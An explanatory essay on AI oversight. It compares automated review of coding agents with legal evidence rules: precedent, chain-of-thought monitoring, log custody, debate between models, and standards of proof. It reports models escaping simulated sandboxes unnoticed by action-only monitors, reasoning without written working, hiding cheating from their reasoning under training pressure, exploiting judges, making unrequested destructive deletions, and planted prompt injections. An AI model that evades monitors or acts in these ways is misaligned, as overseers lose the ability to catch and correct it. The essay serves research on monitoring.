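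There is also evidence that more context can help. When OpenAI let a GPT-5 model that reviews code changes look through the whole codebase and run programs, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changes. This contradicts Anthropic's result less directly than it might seem to, because the code reviewer gathered its extra evidence itself, while Anthropic's reviewer got extra text that the agent had written or that an attacker might have planted.

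Ordinary software could supply some of the missing provenance without showing the reviewer the text of the query result. For example, it could report that the name "abc123" appeared in the result of a query to the cluster and that the job belongs to another user. Engineers would have to write such a check for each kind of fact. An attacker might still plant a misleading name, but a job name or number is much less likely to persuade the reviewer than a paragraph of text.

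### Past cases and prior records

A company may also want to show a reviewer how it decided similar cases before. Consistency is a good reason to do this and the main reason courts follow precedent. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how past cases affect a model's decisions.

They paraphrased nine real policies, such as the rules on refunds from Steam, an online games shop, and wrote 65 requests that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found to be close calls. The model then decided each request alongside three past cases, which were near-copies of it with a few details changed. The researchers varied the facts of the past cases and the decisions recorded for them separately. Without any past cases, the model approved 55% of the requests. With them, it approved these shares:

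| Decision recorded for the past cases | Their facts supported approval | Their facts supported denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44% | 74% |
| None | 33% | 59% |
| Deny | 6% | 29% |

Changing the recorded decisions in past cases from denial to approval raised approvals by about 42 percentage points. The facts of those cases had the opposite effect. With no decisions recorded, approvals were 26 points lower when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial, perhaps because a request looks weaker next to stronger ones. Both effects were somewhat smaller in a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

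In one case, a customer wanted a refund for a game after three hours of play, an hour over the limit for a guaranteed refund. The model was given three past cases, including one involving a player with 120 hours and another involving a player banned from the game. It refused the refund six times out of six when all three past cases were recorded as denials, and granted it every time when the same cases were recorded as approvals.

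Some of this reasoning resembles the use of precedent in law. If a court has granted a refund after 120 hours, someone with three hours has a good argument for one too, which could explain why approvals were highest when weak cases had won. But judges also give reasons, which later judges use to decide whether a difference in the facts matters. The records in this experiment held only an outcome. Undecided cases also changed the model's answers, although they have no authority in law.

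Three people independently judged 40 of the requests. The facts had about the same effect on the model's decisions whether these people would have approved or denied the request, so the facts weren't simply correcting its mistakes. Even accurate records made the model stricter. It approved 44% and 29% of requests in the two conditions where past decisions were recorded correctly, compared with 55% when it saw no past cases.

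The effect of the recorded decisions depended heavily on how similar the past cases were to the new one. When the past cases were variants of someone else's request under the same policy, changing the decisions moved approvals by only nine points, though changing the facts still moved them by 22. Real retrieval systems would find a mixture of close and distant cases, which Yao and colleagues have not tested. They also tried having a model decide each stored case again before showing it to the reviewer. They had hoped this would cut the distortion from wrong records by at least 70%, but the reduction was an estimated 31–50%, partly because the checking model made its own errors.

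These requests were for refunds and insurance payments, not for permission to delete branches, but auto mode's reviewer has made a related mistake by treating one earlier approval as permission for something similar. For past cases to help, each record should probably include the reason for the decision and the fact that settled it. Developers should also test the reviewer with the past outcomes reversed before relying on it.

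A prior record differs from a precedent because it concerns the same party. Part of the case for Rule 404's limits on using such records is that people should be judged for what they did this time, but that reason is weak when a reviewer only blocks an agent's command. An agent's past behaviour may also predict more than a person's does, since thousands of copies share the same training. The reviewer could still give the record too much weight.

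Both companies use an agent's record of denials without making it part of the evidence. Auto mode stops the agent after three denials in a row or 20 in total, and Codex stops it after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The software counts the denials, so the reviewer doesn't have to consider the last one when judging the next command. In auto mode the reviewer presumably never sees the denial, because it goes back to the agent as a tool result. Criminal courts do something similar when they keep a defendant's prior convictions from the jury but take them into account at sentencing.

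### The agent's reasoning as testimony

Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text can show whether an agent that copies a database is making a backup or stealing the data, which the command alone may not show. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring the chain of thought as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

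The hearsay rules suggest how a reviewer could use an agent's reasoning. A party's own words can be used against it but usually not for it. That rule comes from the adversary system and doesn't assume that the words are reliable. An agent's reasoning can be treated the same way for a separate reason, which is that an agent trying to get an action approved has more to gain from reassuring text than from incriminating text. Its reasoning could therefore count as grounds for suspicion but never for approval. A single reviewer that reads everything would struggle to follow such a rule, but two separate reviewers can follow it if one judges the action without seeing the reasoning and the other reads the reasoning and can only raise an alarm. Anthropic describes action review and chain-of-thought monitoring as complementary in this way, and Trębacz and colleagues also recommend chain-of-thought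 monitoring for agents that hide their intentions.

The asymmetry matters because reasoning can mislead. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

A model's reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

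凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. A model that can do that much unwritten work can plan a good deal without leaving evidence. The article also reports that recent models were better at leaving out specified content when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

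AISI's tests also showed a weakness in reviewing a model's actions without its reasoning. Auto mode's reviewer works this way, though it also sees the user's messages. Researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex steps.

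Ordinary progress in AI models seems to make their written reasoning harder to monitor. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues measured how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Models that learned to predict text better in their initial training also reasoned better without writing, as did models with certain changes in architecture. Later training by trial and error, and training on text from other models, could increase models' control over what they wrote. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but expect monitoring to get harder as models improve. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better also reason better without writing.

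Developers can make a model's reasoning less reliable by rewarding reasoning that looks good, which resembles coaching a witness. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a Google safety document on a small training run in which the model's reasoning affected its reward. The share of its cheating on tasks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning its cheating at about the same rate. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out subtler effects.

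Outside reviewers often don't get a model's full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers summaries of the reasoning, and Anthropic's most capable models omit the reasoning by default. A summary is double hearsay because it is a second model's account of what the first one wrote.

These trends weaken clean reasoning as evidence of harmlessness more than they weaken alarming reasoning as evidence of harm. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful, and the reasoning behind 1% of the harmless actions contains an alarming passage. If the reasoning behind 80% of the harmful actions also contains one, clean reasoning lowers the probability of harm from 1% to 0.2%. If that share is only 40%, clean reasoning lowers the probability to 0.6%, but an alarming passage still raises it to 29%, compared with 45% before. A company should therefore keep reading the reasoning but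 give less and less weight to the absence of alarming passages. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish indicators for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on, which would help outsiders judge how much weight clean reasoning still deserves.

### Who keeps the record

This evidence is of little use if someone has changed it. Under Rule 901, a party must offer enough proof that an item is what the party says it is. For a bag of drugs, police do this with a chain of custody, a record of everyone who held the bag between the arrest and the trial.

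*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) explains what the digital equivalents can prove. A hash, a short code computed from a file, shows that the file still matches the version recorded earlier. A digital signature shows which key signed the file, and publishing the hash outside the company shows that the file existed by a certain date. None of these shows that the record is true or complete, so a log can be perfectly preserved and still omit an important command.

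The agent under review should not be the only source of the log. Courts distinguish records made in the ordinary course of business from those made with a dispute in mind. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a train driver's statement about a crash as a routine business record because its main use was in defending the railway against lawsuits. An automatic log of every command is something like a routine record, while an agent's own account of its work is closer to the driver's statement.

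Brömme suggests measuring how complete a log is by dividing the number of required events it contains by the number it should contain. The second number has to come from a source other than the log. Suppose a network gateway counts 200 outgoing connections and the agent's log shows 194 of them. The coverage is 97%, and someone should look for the missing six. If the company had taken the expected number from the agent's log, it would have calculated 100% coverage and missed the gap. Even a correct figure of 100% covers only the kinds of events that someone thought to include in the expected number.

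OpenAI's practice partly fits this advice. By default, Codex keeps its review transcripts in a folder on the user's machine, which is convenient but leaves them close to the agent. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a stronger arrangement, in which Codex can send logs of prompts, approvals, tool results and network decisions to a separate system. At OpenAI, when independent security software monitoring the computers raises an alert, another AI agent uses the Codex logs to work out what the user and the agent were trying to do.

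For each of the reviewer's decisions, Brömme recommends recording which material the reviewer received, which version of the policy applied and how the developer had configured the model. If a filter removed part of the transcript, the log should keep that part too. Similarly, when an American trial judge excludes evidence, the lawyer who offered it must normally put its substance on the record so that an appeals court can tell whether excluding it changed the result.

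## Hearing an argument from each side

Even a complete and reliable record has to be interpreted. In the remote-branch example, the record contains a vague request and a command that deletes shared work. The reviewer alone decides whether the request authorized the command. In court, opposing lawyers would argue both sides of that question.

### Adversarial and inquisitorial trials

In an adversarial trial, the usual kind in the United States and England, each side's lawyers look for evidence, choose witnesses and question them, while the judge or jury mostly listens and then decides. In an inquisitorial trial, common in continental Europe, the judge leads the inquiry and does most of the questioning.

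Adversarial and inquisitorial systems are more alike than their names suggest. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) see the real differences in what the parties do before trial, how they obtain evidence, how involved the judge is and how the court examines witnesses. Diamond and Zeisel (1977) pointed out that lawyers in continental Europe also suggest most of the evidence and may question a witness after the judge has finished.

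Automated review is mostly inquisitorial. OpenAI's Auto-review, which can look things up before it decides, is rather like an investigating judge. According to the encyclopedia entry *Adversary System*, defenders of the adversarial trial doubt that such a judge can keep an open mind or has enough incentive to investigate properly. Economists have analyzed the incentive problem in detail.

### The economic case for advocates

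Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argued that two people who each look for one side's evidence can be easier to motivate than one person who looks for both. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate the model before extending it. Suppose a company must decide whether to tighten an agent's permissions, loosen them or leave them alone. The model makes these assumptions:

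1. There may be a good reason to tighten and, independently, a good reason to loosen. Looking for either one takes effort that the company cannot observe.
2. Investigators may find nothing, but they cannot forge evidence or hide what they find.
3. The company can see the evidence but cannot write an enforceable contract that pays for it, because no outsider could verify it. It can only make pay depend on the decision.
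4. If evidence turns up on one side only, the company moves that way. If it turns up on both sides or neither, the company changes nothing.

The last assumption causes the problem with using a single investigator. An investigator who works hard and finds evidence on both sides produces the same decision as one who does nothing, so the company can't reward the first without also rewarding the second.

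Suppose each search costs the investigator $100 of effort and succeeds 30% of the time. With two advocates, the one arguing for tightening earns a fee only if the company tightens, which happens when she finds something and her opponent doesn't (0.3 × 0.7 = 21%). A fee of $476 earns her $100 on average, which just covers her effort. Her opponent needs the same fee, so the company pays $200 on average for both searches.

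A single investigator earns a fee if the decision moves in either direction. Searching one side gives a 30% chance of that. Searching both raises the chance only to 42%, because evidence from the second search sometimes cancels out evidence from the first. The fee must be at least $833 to make those 12 extra percentage points worth another $100 of effort, so the company pays $350 on average. If each search succeeds half the time, the chance of a fee is 50% whether the investigator searches one side or both, so no fee is large enough to justify the second search.

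Beniers and colleagues add time to the model. If one advocate finds evidence early, the other can no longer win outright and may stop looking, unless the company also pays for a draw. The company can spend less by having the advocates search in turn and setting the second one's fee after seeing what the first found. The decision then takes longer or is based on less searching.

Economists using other models reached different conclusions. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weighed the parties' better information against the neutrality of an ideal inquisitor and found that neither system is always better. Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, found the adversarial procedure better even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties.

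A training reward that depends on the verdict affects a model much as a fee affects a person. A model that earns reward whenever it changes the judge's mind has little reason to look for evidence on both sides. If software can check the evidence, the developer can reward accurate evidence directly, and this argument for advocates no longer applies. The argument also has little bearing on a model that is simply told to consider both sides, since it has no such reward at stake. Testing is needed to find out whether that model searches evenly.

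### What partisanship did to human investigators

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested whether partisans search harder for facts. They had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in a case about a man who stabbed a friend who had knocked him down in a tavern fight. The students bought facts with points, at a rising price, and then chose which facts to pass to the judge. The experimenters told some students to win for a client and based their pay partly on the verdict. They told others to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also set the share of facts that favoured the student's side at 25%, 50% or 75%.

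Partisans bought significantly more facts than neutral students only when the facts were against them. When 25% of the facts favoured their side, they bought about 26 on average, compared with about 20 for the neutral students.

The partisans and the neutral students differed far more in which facts they passed on. On a scale from 0 (the same mix of facts they had found) to 1 (the greatest possible slant), partisans scored between 0.81 and 0.97, and neutral students scored 0.15 or less. Dewatripont and Tirole assume that advocates cannot conceal evidence, but the partisans concealed nearly everything unhelpful to their side, so a judge who hears only one of them is badly informed.

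Diamond and Zeisel doubted that real lawyers would make the extra effort, because a lawyer with many cases may drop a weak one to work on a better one. They also thought that some of the inquisitorial procedures in this research were parodies of European courts.

Diamond and Zeisel were more impressed by another of Thibaut and Walker's experiments, in which some participants first read cases that led them to expect unlawful conduct. Everyone then received 50 short facts, half suggesting the conduct was lawful and half suggesting it was unlawful. The earlier reading influenced verdicts less when two opposing presenters gave the facts than when one presenter gave them all. Diamond and Zeisel suggested that people discount what a partisan says but accept a neutral summary less critically.

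Taking a partisan role also affects a person's own judgment. USC Gould School of Law describes an experiment by its professor Dan Simon in which participants investigated an accusation against a student. Those who investigated for the prosecution were considerably more likely to believe the student guilty than those on the other side, and neutral investigators fell in between. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that such roles distort how lawyers interpret evidence as well as how they present it.

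### Debate and consultancy between models

In an AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, who is a person or a weaker model. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer with no opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 on the theory that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In early experiments, debate produced clear gains mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, and weaker or no gains when the judge could see everything.

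Automated reviewers usually see the action they are judging, so the harder setting matters more for them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles whose answers software could check. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate version, another copy of the same model acted as a critic and said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The critic was free to agree, so no model had to defend something it thought false.

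The researchers scored each judge on how well it recognised correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. In those three pairs, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct ones they rejected stayed about the same. On the programming problems, judges still scored lower than in debate when a second consultant replaced the critic.

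In the three successful pairs, the critic was better at spotting wrong solutions than the judge was alone, and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither was true of the other two pairs. Without a critic, one judge, GPT-OSS-20B, checked the work itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31% and mostly summarised the disagreement instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the successful pairs were also the most capable ones.

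Further rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. In 94–99% of cases, judges who read only one critique reached the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the contest with a joint search for the truth. They took 620 difficult exam questions on which two strong models had disagreed and one of them was right. In the debate version, each model had to defend its original answer for up to five turns. In the joint version, the models looked for the point on which their disagreement turned, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weak judge then gave a final answer:

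| What the judge received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
| Two separate opinions | 57.0% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| A joint attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

In each case, one of the two models was right, so a judge who chose between them at random would have scored 50%, about the same as after a debate. A judge who always trusted the better model would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than with joint resolution, but a real judge might not know which model was better.

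The benefit also depended on the judge. With one pair of models, joint resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can get useful information from a dispute.

Joint resolution leaves the judge little to decide. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one judge accepted 605 of their 607 joint answers. More than a third of the joint answers were wrong, and the researchers call these cases agreement traps. The researchers also assume that both models are honest. An agent seeking approval for a harmful command would benefit from agreeing privately with its critic, so this procedure suits hard technical questions better than suspected misconduct.

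Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used both people and models as judges. Their 507 human participants judged claims about unfamiliar technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and about half started with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who had three turns of up to 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who had a single consultant. Because the debate group started lower, the two groups differed less in their final accuracy than in how much their accuracy changed.

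Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a false belief and found that debate often failed to correct it. This result is harder to interpret because a model that keeps the belief may just be following its instructions.

The type of question probably explains part of the conflict with Elasky and colleagues' findings. A judge can trace a program on the input that a critic says will break it, but can't confirm a claim about 1970s aviation policy from the transcript alone. The debaters' roles also differed, since one of Carro's debaters always had to defend a falsehood.

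Researchers also use "debate" for a discussion in which several models try to agree on an answer without a separate judge. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Japanese legal questions. One mid-sized model rose from 80.9% correct alone to 88.5% when several copies had to reach agreement, while a weaker model fell from 71.9% to 64.5%. In tests with another model, more participants helped slightly, but more rounds made the answers worse. Carro and colleagues also found that three copies of one model became less accurate when they had to agree, so a panel of reviewers should probably vote without discussion.

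### When the agent should be allowed to argue

Debate lets the agent defend its action, while auto mode removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the reviewer. The experiments give both designs some support. An agent that explains itself without an opponent to rebut it is acting as a consultant, and Elasky and colleagues found that one-sided argument made judges more inclined to accept both correct and incorrect solutions. Restoring the agent's explanations to auto mode without adding an opponent would therefore turn it into consultancy, which is weaker than debate.

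But if the agent is silent, the reviewer may miss relevant information. Suppose the agent has confirmed that the work on all 20 branches it wants to delete is already part of the main project. Deleting them would then destroy much less than it seems to, but auto mode's reviewer wouldn't learn that from the agent.

The agent could supply this fact without making an argument. Software can test the claim "All 20 branches have been merged" in a second. "The user obviously meant the shared copies" is an attempt at persuasion, and the reviewer can judge what the user meant from the user's own words. Requiring the agent to fill in a fixed form with the type of claim and the branch names would also leave less room for hostile text.

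*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) develops a strict version of this idea for a person checking a stronger model's claim. The person asks for details and counts a check as evidence only if the claim could have failed it. Clarifying answers can only guide the next check. This limits how often the person accepts a false claim, whatever the model says, if each check has a known chance of exposing the falsehood.

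That chance can be small. If one of the 20 branches holds unmerged work, checking a random branch finds it only 5% of the time. Software can check all 20, but a reviewer facing thousands of lines of changes can't examine every line that closely. If an opponent points to the seventh branch, the reviewer only has to check that one. This is probably why a good critic helps a weaker judge, and why a critic that can't find the flaw adds nothing.

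Whether the agent should speak therefore depends on whether anyone can check its claims and whether anyone will answer them:

| | Nobody argues the other side | A capable critic argues the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Claims can be checked | Accept specific facts from the agent, and count only those that pass a check | Accept the agent's case and one critique, and check the disputed points |
| Claims cannot be checked | Leave the agent's argument out | Show both arguments to a person if the stakes justify it; test an AI reviewer on such cases first |

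The critic must be allowed to agree with the agent. Brown and colleagues found that unsupported notes claiming failure easily swayed AI reviewers, so a critic that always had to object would cause more wrongful blocks.

Argument also takes time. A user waiting for a command to run will not tolerate five rounds of it, but a single critique may be fast enough. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer denied seven requests. Hearing from the agent before those seven denials would add almost no work, but it could correct only wrongful denials. To catch wrongful approvals, a critic would also have to examine the 713 requests the reviewer approved, roughly doubling the number of reviews. A company could use the critic only for irreversible actions, such as deleting shared work.

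Review after the fact leaves much more time, so when a monitor flags a transcript and nothing urgent depends on the answer, one model can argue that the agent did wrong and another can defend it. Asking the agent to defend itself is riskier, because a fresh copy may invent a plausible motive for something it doesn't remember doing. When the accused is a person whose user account is at stake, fairness is another reason to hear them, whether or not it makes the verdict more accurate.

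### What makes opposing advocates safe to rely on

Courts can tolerate partisan lawyers because other safeguards limit the damage. The lawyers have opposed interests, witnesses who lie risk prosecution for perjury, and each side must disclose some of its evidence to the other. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), for example, American prosecutors must give the defence material evidence that favours the defendant. Lind and colleagues' experiment with students shows why such a rule is necessary.

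Disclosure is the easiest of these protections to build. Software can give both models the same log directly, so neither can withhold a command that hurts its case. The critic could also read the files and web pages that auto mode hides from its reviewer, and pass on only specific claims for checking. Hostile text in those sources might hijack the critic, but any false claim it passed on would still have to survive a check.

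Giving models opposed interests takes more than telling them to disagree. That instruction changes what a model writes, but two copies of one model may still overlook the same flaw. Training can create a real conflict by rewarding each debater when the judge chooses its side. Carro and colleagues summarise recent experiments with debate training. In one, training debaters against a weaker judge made answers to mathematics problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, debate training reduced cheating for reward compared with training on an AI judge's feedback without a debate. A model, like a lawyer, can win the judge's approval without being right, so developers need to measure accuracy as well as approval.

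A model can't be imprisoned for perjury, but training can penalise false statements. To deter lying, the penalty has to outweigh the gain from undetected lies. If checks catch 5% of false claims, the penalty for a caught claim must be more than 19 times the gain from an uncaught one. If a good critic raises the detection rate to 50%, the penalty only has to exceed the gain. Outside training, software can refuse the requested action and stop the session when an agent's claim proves false. However, honest mistakes would trigger the same response, and an agent might learn to make vaguer claims. Requiring claims in a form that software can check limits this vagueness.

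The two sides also need comparable resources. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that adversarial trials achieve a given level of justice at lower social cost, but can produce large inequalities because each party's private wealth limits what it can investigate. A developer can give an agent and its critic equal time, tools and computing power much more easily than a state can equalise two legal budgets. It is harder to find a critic of equal ability when the agent is the company's best model. Before relying on a critic, the developer should measure whether it finds more wrong actions than the reviewer does alone, and whether the reviewer still checks the evidence after seeing the critic's argument.

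## How sure the reviewer must be before it acts

A reviewer will often still be unsure after weighing the evidence and perhaps a critic's argument. In the remote-branch example, it might put the chance that the programmer meant only the local copies at 60%. That seems more than enough to block the deletion and ask, but far too little to close the programmer's account. Lawyers call the required level of confidence the standard of proof, and it is higher for some decisions than for others.

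### The legal ladder

American law has five main levels:

| Standard | What it permits | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief stop by the police | No agreed figure, but less than probable cause |
| Probable cause | An arrest or a search | A "fair probability", possibly below 50% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Judgment in an ordinary civil case | More than 50% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Deportation, commitment to a mental hospital | Perhaps 75% |
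| Beyond reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | Perhaps 95% |

Courts define standards of proof in words. Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, give 75% as a possible reading of "clear and convincing evidence" and 95% for "beyond a reasonable doubt", although they oppose deciding trials by numbers.

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court explained why courts use different standards of proof. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He accepted that he was mentally ill but denied that he was probably dangerous, and he wanted the jury to apply the criminal standard. The Texas Supreme Court thought the ordinary civil standard was enough. The US Supreme Court chose the intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence.

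In Addington v. Texas, the Supreme Court reasoned that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. The parties share that risk about equally in a dispute over money, while society takes on nearly all of it in a criminal trial. Addington could lose his liberty indefinitely, which was worse than anything the state stood to lose, so the civil standard was too low.

The Court had several reasons for not requiring the criminal standard, and two of them matter for automated review. Psychiatrists can rarely be that certain, so the state might have been unable to commit people who badly needed treatment. Doctors, family and friends would also keep observing the patient and have chances to correct a wrongful commitment. A standard can be too high for anyone to meet, and a mistake that someone is likely to catch later needs less protection in advance.

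The Court admitted that nobody knew how well jurors could tell the three upper standards apart. Developers can test this with an AI reviewer by checking whether about 75% of the cases it rates at 75% turn out to be harmful. Allen and Stein object to numbers partly because courts don't know how often the relevant events happen. A company that reviews millions of actions can collect that data, at least for cases where it later learns the truth.

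Allen and Stein discuss a problem with using numbers. Suppose a plaintiff must prove two independent facts, each 70% likely. Each fact meets the civil standard, but the chance that both are true is only 49%. Allen and Stein think courts avoid this problem by comparing the two sides' whole stories. A reviewer that uses probabilities has to combine them. If a deletion is wrong only when the branches are shared and the user did not authorise it, a reviewer that is 93% sure of each point should be only about 86% sure that the deletion is wrong.

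### Setting the threshold from the costs of error

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, S the harm from a wrong sanction (including a wrong block), and R the harm from a wrong release.

1. If the reviewer acts, it makes a mistake only when the case is harmless. The expected cost is (1 − p) × S.
2. If it lets the case go, it makes a mistake only when the case is harmful. The expected cost is p × R.
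3. Acting is at least as good as letting go when p × R ≥ (1 − p) × S.
4. Rearranging gives p ≥ S / (S + R).

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10 / (10 + 1), or about 0.91. If a missed harm is ten times as bad as a wrong block, a safety gate should block a command when the probability of harm is above 1 / (1 + 10), or about 0.09. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, the civil standard. A reviewer that puts the probability of harm at 60% should therefore block the command, even though that probability would be too low for a criminal conviction.

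The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs of the two errors, so multiplying both costs by the same number doesn't change it. High stakes alone therefore don't justify the criminal standard, though people often cite them as the reason for it. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, notes that high stakes make a wrongful acquittal worse too.

Wrongly blocking a command usually does little harm. Anthropic says that in auto mode the agent only has to retry once, because it learns why the reviewer refused and usually finds another way. Suppose a retry takes one minute and a wrongful deletion wastes two working days, or 960 minutes. The reviewer should then block any command whose probability of being a wrongful deletion exceeds 1/961, or about 0.1%, so it should block even commands that are very probably harmless. Wrongful blocks do more harm when Claude Code runs with no user present,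 because repeated denials then end the whole process.

### Auto mode's error rates

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it published these error rates for the fast filter alone and for both stages together:

| Actions tested | Number | Error measured | First stage | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary actions | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
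| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The false positive rate is fairly precise. The full pipeline blocked about 40 of the 10,000 ordinary actions, and chance alone would put the true rate for such traffic between roughly 0.3% and 0.5%. The miss rate of 17% rests on only 52 actions, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 30%. (The first stage's 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of cases, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

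A sample of 52 is enough to show that auto mode misses a substantial minority of such actions, but too small to show whether it is better or worse than a rival that misses 10%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or that were flagged later.

The comparison between the two stages is more reliable because both rates come from the same 52 actions. The second stage released about five dangerous actions that the first would have blocked.

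In one of Anthropic's later tests of auto mode, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and the researchers replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. As testers grew used to the prompts, their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

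In a separate test, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Anthropic did not publish a new false positive rate with these results, so it is unclear whether the reviewer also began to block more harmless actions.

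A miss rate counts every miss equally, but the threshold formula weighs each miss by the harm it does, which can make a large difference. Auto-review caught 99.3% of prompt injections, but its catch rate fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering. They say the reviewer let most of the missed cases through because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

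### What a flag can justify

The share of auto mode's flags that are correct depends on these error rates and on how many of the actions that reach the reviewer are harmful, which Anthropic has not published. If one in 1,000 were harmful, for example, 100,000 actions would include 100 harmful ones.

- The first stage catches about 93 of the harmful actions and also flags about 8,490 harmless ones. About 1% of its flags are correct.
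- The full pipeline blocks about 83 of the harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones. About 17% of its blocks are correct.

(This 17% has nothing to do with the miss rate of 17%. The two figures happen to coincide.)

The uncertainty from the small sample matters little here. With a miss rate of 9% or 30%, between 15% and 19% of the final blocks would be correct. The base rate matters far more. About 68% of the final blocks would be correct if one action in 100 were harmful, but only about 2% if one in 10,000 were.

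A reviewer that is right in only one block out of six (17%) is still well above the safety gate's threshold of 9%. Its blocks are justified on average because each wrong one does so little damage. That average includes borderline cases, which are less likely to be harmful, so a developer should check those separately before setting the cut-off.

The same 17% is far below Blackstone's 91%. If a company closed an account for every blocked command, five of every six closures would be mistakes. A first-stage flag is correct about 1% of the time, which is too low even for the safety gate but can justify a second look that takes a few seconds.

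OpenAI warns developers that a flag does not establish a violation. It tells them to treat the category in an alert as something to investigate, and to have a person compare what the agent did with what the developers wanted it to do.

Figures from real use support this caution. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A company that treated every flag as proof of serious misconduct would have been wrong more than nine times in ten, though the other sessions may have contained lesser harms that were correctly flagged.

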